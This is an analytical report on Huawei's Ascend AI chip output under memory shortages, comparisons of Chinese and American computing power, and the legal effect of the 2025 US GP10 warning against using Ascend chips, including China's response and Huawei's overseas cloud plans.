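CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has been slow to fill the gap. It had capacity for about 250,000 wafers of memory a month in 2025 but lacked the tools to turn much of it into HBM, which took only about 5,000 wafers a month at the end of that year. Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, expects that figure to reach 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Epoch treats these as year-end rates and allows five months for a wafer to become part of a finished Ascend, so most of the growth in 2026 will not produce chips until 2027. Together, these two assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese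 HBM by three quarters.

The best evidence that memory is the tightest limit is a calculation by Patel and colleagues. They found that Huawei could make about 300,000 910Cs in 2026 with Chinese HBM alone, but more than 5 million if it had enough HBM for every die.

### Two versions of the Ascend 950

Huawei responded by designing two versions of its 2026 chip with the same processing dies but different memory. The 950PR has 128 GB of memory and reads it at 1.6 terabytes per second. The 950DT has up to 144 GB and reads it at 4 terabytes per second. Reading all its memory once therefore takes the 950PR about 80 milliseconds and the 950DT about 36 milliseconds.

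The 950PR's slower memory matters less for reading prompts (prefill) than for generating answers (decoding), so Huawei sells that chip for prefill and saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT.

Huawei calls the 950PR's memory custom. Epoch thinks it is close to LPDDR, a cheaper, slower kind of memory that phones also use and that CXMT makes in large quantities. A purported photograph of the chip supports this, because the memory modules sit too far from the processing dies to be HBM. The timing also fits, because the 950PR was in mass production at the start of 2026, when CXMT was making very little HBM, while the 950DT was due only towards the end of the year.

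### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch built its production estimate from these separate supplies of memory. It counts each 950 as about half an H100 and each 910C as about three-quarters, which gives roughly the following:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign stockpile | 430,000 | 330,000 |
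| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 870,000 |

Epoch's own median estimate of Huawei's output is 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, so Huawei's output would be just under 4% of Nvidia's. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) attribute the gap to Huawei making about a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the performance.

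More than two-fifths of the computing power in the table depends on foreign HBM, from a stockpile that is running out or from smugglers. The smuggling figure is the least certain. Epoch inferred it from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte, and calls the result highly speculative. The 950PR figure has better support because it comes from a report of Huawei's shipping plans.

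### Why production estimates differ

Published figures for Ascend production range from 200,000 chips to well over a million. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a congressional hearing on 12 June 2025 that Huawei's capacity for that year was "at or below 200,000" chips, according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) gives the same number. The Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million chips in 2026.

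| Source | Published | Year covered | Unit counted | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS (Kessler) | June 2025 | 2025 | Chips, as production capacity | 200,000 or fewer |
| SemiAnalysis (Patel and colleagues) | September 2025 | 2024 | Chips shipped | 507,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | 2025 | Chips shipped | 805,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | September 2025 | 2026 | 910Cs, using Chinese HBM only | 250,000–300,000 |
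| Bloomberg (Gulf News) | September 2025 | 2025 | Dies, including inventory | Up to 1 million |
| Bloomberg | September 2025 | 2026 | Dies, including inventory | Up to 1.6 million |
| Wall Street Journal | By September 2026 | 2026 | Chips shipped | 1.5 million |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 2025 | Chips produced | 800,000 |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | 2026 | Chips produced | 1.5 million |

Some of the disagreement comes from the units. Bloomberg's 1.6 million dies look like the Wall Street Journal's 1.5 million chips, but they would make less than half as many. Huawei planned 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip with four:

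600,000 × 2 + 100,000 × 4 = 1.6 million dies, or 700,000 chips

Epoch's estimate of 1.5 million chips amounts to 3 million dies, nearly twice Bloomberg's total. In the year between the two estimates, Huawei settled on the 950, which has smaller dies, and found a way to make half its chips without HBM.

The 950PR also accounts for most of the difference between SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2026 and Epoch's. SemiAnalysis had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, and it counted only chips with Chinese HBM. The two estimates for those chips are close, at 250,000–300,000 from SemiAnalysis and 240,000 from Epoch. The rest of Epoch's total comes from the 950PR, the remaining stockpile and smuggling.

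Kessler's figure for 2025 is harder to reconcile with the others. He was describing production capacity, so he may have excluded chips Huawei assembled from its stock of TSMC dies. But Bloomberg's sources said Huawei had 200,000 910Cs for sale that year and another 100,000 reserved for its own cloud business and possibly some state projects. By that count, the 910C alone exceeded his limit for all Ascend chips. If Huawei shipped about 800,000 chips, as SemiAnalysis and Epoch estimate, his figure was too low by a factor of about four.

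The exact number of Ascend chips matters less to the comparison with Nvidia. Even on the generous assumption that Huawei would produce 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that it would have only 4% of Nvidia's computing power in the first year and 2% in the second.

### Forecasts for 2028 and 2030

If Huawei had only Chinese HBM to work with, Epoch estimates, it could produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output that year. The shortage of memory would by then be much less severe. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as China can supply to Huawei in 2026, but would have only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, however, its lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory would grow from 2.7 times to 9:

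2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200 times Huawei's output

2028: 11 × 9 ≈ 100 times Huawei's output

The second factor grows because Nvidia is moving production to newer chips, mainly the Rubin Ultra by 2028, with more computing power per gigabyte of memory. Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, also fits about twice as many transistors into each square millimetre as SMIC does, an advantage Epoch expects to last until at least 2030. Huawei plans to compensate by stacking processing dies, but not in an Ascend chip before 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to do the same in 2028.

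Smuggling HBM would not bring Huawei close to Nvidia. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, at a cost of more than $40 billion, its output in 2028 would be only 11% of Nvidia's. Epoch also considered a very optimistic scenario for 2030, in which Chinese HBM production is 18 times as high as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12–18 million H100-equivalents, still less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

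The 1% figure is probably too low as a prediction of Huawei's total output, because it leaves out chips like the 950PR, which account for more than two-fifths of Huawei's computing power in 2026. Huawei's published plans include no more chips of this kind, but the company has an obvious reason to make them if HBM stays scarce. But the figure could be too high, since Epoch assumes that dies and packaging will keep up with the memory supply.

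The forecast looks better for Huawei when measured by memory bandwidth, which often matters more for inference. Huawei's output would then be 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028, again assuming it uses only Chinese HBM.

### China's total computing power

Huawei makes fewer than half of China's own AI chips. China Money Network's *China’s Struggle to Reduce Dependency on Nvidia Amid AI Chip Shortage* (2026) puts the 2026 supply from all Chinese designers at 3.5 million chips, about 1 million of them made abroad. Demand exceeds 5 million. Chinese companies make up the difference by importing, smuggling or renting foreign chips.

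ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* (April 2026) added up these sources to get about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later estimated 4.6 million for the end of 2026 in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (2026). The Korean news report *中 AI 연산력 46% 엔비디아 칩 의존* (정, 2026) gives the shares that are rented and smuggled.

| Source of computing | ChinaTalk, April 2026 (millions of H100-equivalents) | Institute for Progress, end of 2026 (millions) |
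|---|---|---|
| Chinese-designed chips | 0.9 | 2.5, including legal imports |
| Legally imported chips | 0.46 | Included above |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | About 1 |
| Computing rented abroad | 1.0 | About 1 |
| Total | 2.8 | 4.6 |

ChinaTalk attributes 904,000 H100-equivalents to domestic chips, and Huawei accounts for about 700,000 of them. The estimate for legal imports is the most reliable, because Nvidia and AMD report their sales. It includes about 1.5 million H20s, counted as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, which understates their value for inference. Chinese companies have also been buying Nvidia's workstation chips, such as the RTX Pro 6000D, for simpler work.

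The smuggling figures are much less certain. ChinaTalk ran 200,000 simulations with different assumptions about the 2025 trade, and the median estimate was 240,000 H100-equivalents smuggled. After news of an alleged $2.6 billion scheme, the median rose to 312,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence of nearly 300,000 by the end of 2025 in indictments and press investigations. Allowing for undetected shipments, it estimated 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

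The amount of computing power China rents is the least certain of all, because cloud companies do not disclose how much they provide to Chinese customers. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post from May 2026, puts it between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Single contracts can be very large. Tencent has agreed to lease 100,000 processors from Oracle in Southeast Asia, according to China Money Network. If they are similar to Nvidia's B200, which is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s, the lease would provide three times the computing power Epoch estimates for Huawei's data centre at Horinger.

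ChinaTalk checked its total by estimating how much computing Chinese developers need to train and run their models, and again got about 2.8 million. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but the second method relied even more on guesswork, and the 90% interval for ChinaTalk's first estimate runs from 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

The Institute for Progress expected China's total to reach 8.8 million by the end of 2027, with the rented part growing from 1 million to 2.8 million. About 65% of the total would be on American-designed chips, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). This forecast predates the US restrictions on overseas rentals in November 2026. If the rule holds rentals at 1 million and nothing replaces the lost growth, the 2027 total would fall to about 7 million. 정 reports early signs of an effect. Nvidia has reportedly told its partners to stop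 shipping servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to more than a year if it loses access to computing abroad.

### How large the American lead is

The Institute for Progress estimates that the US has about 8 times as much computing power as China, and that the top five American developers have 10 times as much as the top five Chinese developers. The second ratio is higher because the top five developers hold a larger share of their country's computing power in the US than in China. ServerNews also cites an estimate from the institute that the US has about 16 times as much computing power for training.

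Rhodium Group compares the computing power installed in the United States, whoever uses it, with all the computing power available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. Its ratio of US to Chinese computing power starts at about 6 and ends between 3 and 17 in 2030, depending on US policy and how much Chinese chip production grows.

| Comparison | American side | Chinese side | Ratio |
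|---|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, national | Country's total | Country's total | 8 |
| Institute for Progress, developers | Top five developers | Top five developers | 10 |
| Rhodium Group | Computers installed in the US | Everything available to Chinese firms | 6, then 3–17 in 2030 |
| Epoch AI | Nvidia's worldwide output in 2026 | Huawei's output in 2026 | About 25 |

Epoch's ratio is much higher because it compares two companies' production in one year. Nvidia sells to the whole world, while China also has older chips, chips from other makers and access to Nvidia's products. Rhodium's method understates American companies' lead because it leaves out the data centres they use in other countries. It may also count the computers that Chinese firms rent in the United States twice, once for each country.

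All the national ratios depend on how much computing power Chinese firms rent, which is poorly known. If they rent 3 million H100-equivalents instead of 1 million, the Institute for Progress's total for China rises from 4.6 million to 6.6 million, and a lead of 8 to 1 shrinks to less than 6 to 1.

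## The May 2025 US warning about using Ascend chips

US export controls mostly restrict sellers. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), issued on 13 May, was unusual because it also addressed buyers and users. It warned companies everywhere that using Huawei's Ascend chips could break American law, even if they bought and ran the chips in China.

### The legal argument

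General Prohibition 10 (GP10) works somewhat like a law against handling stolen goods. People may not sell, buy, order, finance, transport, store, lend, service or use an item subject to US export regulations if they know that someone has violated those regulations in connection with it, or is about to.

BIS applied the rule to Chinese AI chips in five steps:

1. The chip exceeds the performance limits in entry 3A090 of the US control list, and the company that designed or made it has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
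2. The designer probably used American software or technology, or the factory used equipment derived from American technology. Either would bring the chip under US export rules.
3. The designer therefore probably needed a US licence to send its design files to the factory, and the factory needed one to send back the finished chips. The involvement of certain companies on the Entity List, such as Huawei, could also require a licence.
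4. Unless the companies obtained those licences, somebody probably broke the regulations while making the chip.
5. Anyone who knows this and still buys, finances, services or uses the chip without BIS's permission violates GP10.

BIS relied on a "high probability" that the companies had needed a licence, rather than tracing the history of any particular chip. Lichtenbaum (2025), a lawyer at Covington & Burling who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, explains in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* why this may be enough. "Knowledge" in the regulations includes awareness of a high probability, and BIS gave the whole industry that awareness by publishing its warning.

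The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples. Violators could face prison, fines or the loss of export privileges. BIS expects buyers to ask their supplier, before they do anything with the chip, whether the US authorised both the transfer of the production technology to the factory and the transfer of the finished chip back from it. Few Ascend buyers are likely to get a satisfactory answer.

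BIS said it would not take enforcement action against anyone who obtains a chip solely to analyse its technical capabilities, for example by taking it apart. The exemption refers to an "individual" chip, so it might not protect a company that tests its own models on a rack of Ascend chips before deciding whether to switch.

### The change to the announcement

The department's first public statement was stronger than the guidance. On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025) quoted the department as saying that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violates US export controls. In the guidance, BIS wrote only that such use "risks violating" them.

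The department removed the phrase within days, The Japan Times reported. A 16 May note in Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) mentions that BIS had published an updated press release. The updated release, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), still has the original date but refers only to "the risks of using" Chinese chips.

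The new wording fits the guidance better, because BIS had argued from probabilities without establishing a violation. But the new wording did not narrow the warning geographically. BIS had addressed the guidance to "all persons and companies in the United States and abroad". China's Ministry of Commerce therefore had a good case when it argued, as the state broadcaster CGTN (2025) reported on 19 May, that Washington had changed the language but kept the substance.

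### Why the warning also covers the Ascend 950

Huawei's newer Ascend 950 is not among the three named chips, but BIS described its list as illustrative and the performance limits apply to any Chinese chip. TechNode's figures for the cloud service work out at about 977 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each chip, which gives a total processing performance (TPP) of:

977 × 8 ≈ 7,800

The main limit is 4,800, so the 950PR and the 950DT, which differ only in their memory, both exceed it by more than 60%.

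The evidence that somebody broke the rules is a little different for the 950. Many of the older chips contain dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC despite the US ban. The 950 depends mainly on SMIC, so the case against it rests on the equipment in SMIC's factories and the software Huawei used to design the chip. That case would weaken if Huawei learned to make chips with only Chinese tools. For now, any 950DT that contains smuggled high-bandwidth memory would give BIS a second reason to act.

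### How lawyers read the guidance

Law firms disagreed about how strictly to read the warning. O'Melveny told clients that using the chips anywhere "likely violates" US controls. Miller & Chevalier emphasised the extra checks that companies should make. Crowell's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) gave the strictest reading, concluding that the guidance "amounts to prohibitions" on Americans and foreigners alike. A company could in principle show that its chips were legal, but Crowell expected this to be difficult. The usual exceptions to licence requirements would not help, because GP10 requires a separate waiver.

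BIS had previously used GP10 much more narrowly. Typically, a company discovered that it had exported something illegally, reported itself, and had to stop dealing with the item until BIS gave it a waiver. Lichtenbaum traces the broader approach to 2022, when BIS began publishing lists of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia in violation of US controls, so that a mechanic who serviced a listed aircraft could not claim to be unaware of the violation.

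The aircraft lists are an imperfect precedent for the Ascend warning. BIS identified individual aircraft by where they had flown, whereas with Ascend it named whole product lines and inferred how Huawei and its suppliers had made them. A company accused of using an Ascend chip could still dispute that inference, though most of the evidence it would need would be in China.

BIS officials have also interpreted GP10 very broadly in talks with industry groups. They have said a company could face enforcement for supplying any part that someone else then builds into a server containing an Ascend. They would also treat a software update as "servicing" the chip if the software supports its use. Lichtenbaum calls the legal basis for this position "unclear", because a company that sells a part for a server is arguably neither using nor servicing the Ascend inside it. He urged BIS to put its interpretation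 and reasoning in an official document.

### Enforcement and China's response

The US has little direct power over an Ascend user inside China. Its officials cannot inspect a Chinese data centre without permission, and Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019. But the US can restrict a user's access to American products. Crowell notes that BIS can add a foreign company to the Entity List for acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, even if the company has broken no US law. That threat would worry ByteDance, which leases Nvidia chips abroad, more than it would worry a company that works only in China with Chinese equipment.

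BIS has shown little public sign of acting on the warning. China Telecom openly described training its Xing4 model on the Ascend 910C, one of the three chips BIS had named. BIS's announcement of its November 2026 rule on remote access does not mention Ascend, and recent press accounts of Ascend services for foreign customers mention no penalties. This is weak evidence that BIS has not acted, since investigations and private warnings may never become public.

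China treated the guidance as a breach of a trade truce. In talks in Geneva earlier that month, the US had agreed to cut its tariffs on Chinese goods from 145% to 30%, and China had cut its own to 10%, according to Fortune (2025). China accused Washington of undermining those talks. On 21 May, its Ministry of Commerce warned that anyone who carried out the US restrictions or helped to enforce them risked violating Chinese law, including the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Wang (2025), in *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*, and Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* both quote the warning.

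A multinational company with a Chinese subsidiary could face penalties in the US for using Ascend chips and in China for refusing to use them. The Chinese penalties are probably easier to avoid, because a company can choose another chip for its speed or software without mentioning the US guidance.

China has since shown that it will use such powers. On 2 May 2026 it issued the first order under its 2021 blocking rules, as Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) describes. The order barred people and companies in China, including foreign companies' subsidiaries, from complying with US sanctions on five refineries that had allegedly traded with Iran. Beijing could issue a similar order about Ascend chips.

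### Huawei's plans abroad

In June 2026 Mark Chen, the head of Huawei Cloud in Latin America, confirmed that the company was studying whether to use its newest Ascend chips in its services there. He gave no timetable and described the 950 family as "still in the early stages" of deployment in China, according to *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says* (Patrick, 2026). By September Huawei was also exploring Malaysia and Egypt. A Bloomberg report that The Straits Times ran in 2026, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, described these efforts as part of a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese technology.

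According to the same report, the campaign was difficult because Huawei was short of chips. It had just raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, telling customers that components were scarce. Four days later, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company had put its overseas plans aside.

Yet Huawei Cloud opened its Ascend 950 service to foreign customers on 30 November, the date it had announced in September. These reports are compatible if Huawei is keeping the chips in China and selling access to them. The launch report, TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026), does not give the location of the machines. They are most likely in China, given the shortage, but this is an inference.

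Another project already works this way. In mid-November a cluster of Ascend 950DTs for foreign customers opened in Shantou, on China's southern coast, beside a landing station for China Telecom's undersea cables. ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026), relaying the South China Morning Post, calls this arrangement "token export". Foreign users send requests to China, where the chips process them, and only the answers go back. Huawei developed the project with several other Chinese companies, including Guangdong Tianyima Information Industry, which operates it.

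The Shantou cluster cost about $150 million, which limits its size. Huawei's revenue forecast of $12 billion and Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million chips for 2026 suggest an average price of roughly $8,000:

$150 million ÷ $8,000 ≈ 19,000 chips

Even if the whole budget had been spent on chips at that price, the cluster would contain little more than 1% of Huawei's output for the year. The true share is probably smaller, because the budget also had to cover other equipment and the 950DT is the more expensive version.

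Huawei may still put chips in other countries. TransMedia's *Brasil, Chile, México y Colombia los cuatro países para nuevas inversiones* (2026), a Chilean report, lists Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Colombia as locations for new Huawei data centres with 950DT chips. The report is weaker evidence than Chen's interview, but if the plans are real, they would be a change from September.

### Whether renting a chip counts as using it

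A foreign customer of these services never physically handles an Ascend chip. BIS did not mention cloud services in its GP10 guidance, so it is uncertain whether such a customer "uses" the chip in the legal sense.

US law has treated remote access differently from shipment. Representative Michael Lawler, who introduced a bill to control remote access, told Congress that "physical export controls" did not cover it (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*). The November 2026 rule partly closed that gap for Chinese companies renting American chips in other countries, but it does not address foreigners renting Chinese chips in China.

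The old gap offers those foreigners little protection, however. Lawler was concerned that renting a chip did not count as exporting it, but GP10 also forbids using a chip, which requires no new export. A company that rents a whole Ascend cluster and runs its own training program on it is using the chips in the ordinary sense. BIS's broad view of "servicing" suggests that it would agree.

The case is weaker against a customer who sends a question to a model and gets text back. Huawei or another operator controls the chips, and the customer may not know which kind produced the answer. Without that knowledge, the customer does not violate GP10. A customer of a service advertised as "Ascend 950" could hardly claim not to know.

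### Law or scarcity

Most of the direct evidence suggests that Ascend chips have stayed in China more because of scarcity than because of US law. Chinese demand is well above domestic supply, so Huawei can sell nearly everything it makes in China. The reported reason for shelving the global rollout was Chinese demand. When declining to give a timetable for Latin America, Chen also said that deployment in China was at an early stage.

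The effect of the law is harder to see, because a company that avoids Ascend on its lawyers' advice has no reason to announce it. The effect is probably strongest among foreign data-centre operators. Most of them depend on Nvidia, and a few thousand Ascends would not be worth risking their access to American chips, even if punishment were unlikely. The law may also make token export more attractive, since the customer never has to own or import a chip. Even without the law, though, scarcity would give Huawei a reason to keep its hardware where Chinese customers can use it too.

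The November 2026 rule could discourage foreign buyers from using Ascend chips or encourage them to do so. It requires licences for advanced American chips going to Malaysia and Brazil, two of the countries where Huawei has reportedly considered using Ascend. Washington could threaten to withhold those licences from anyone who installs Huawei's chips, but buyers who cannot get a licence would have less to lose by turning to Huawei. By limiting what Chinese companies can rent abroad, the rule will also increase demand for Ascend in China and leave fewer chips to export.
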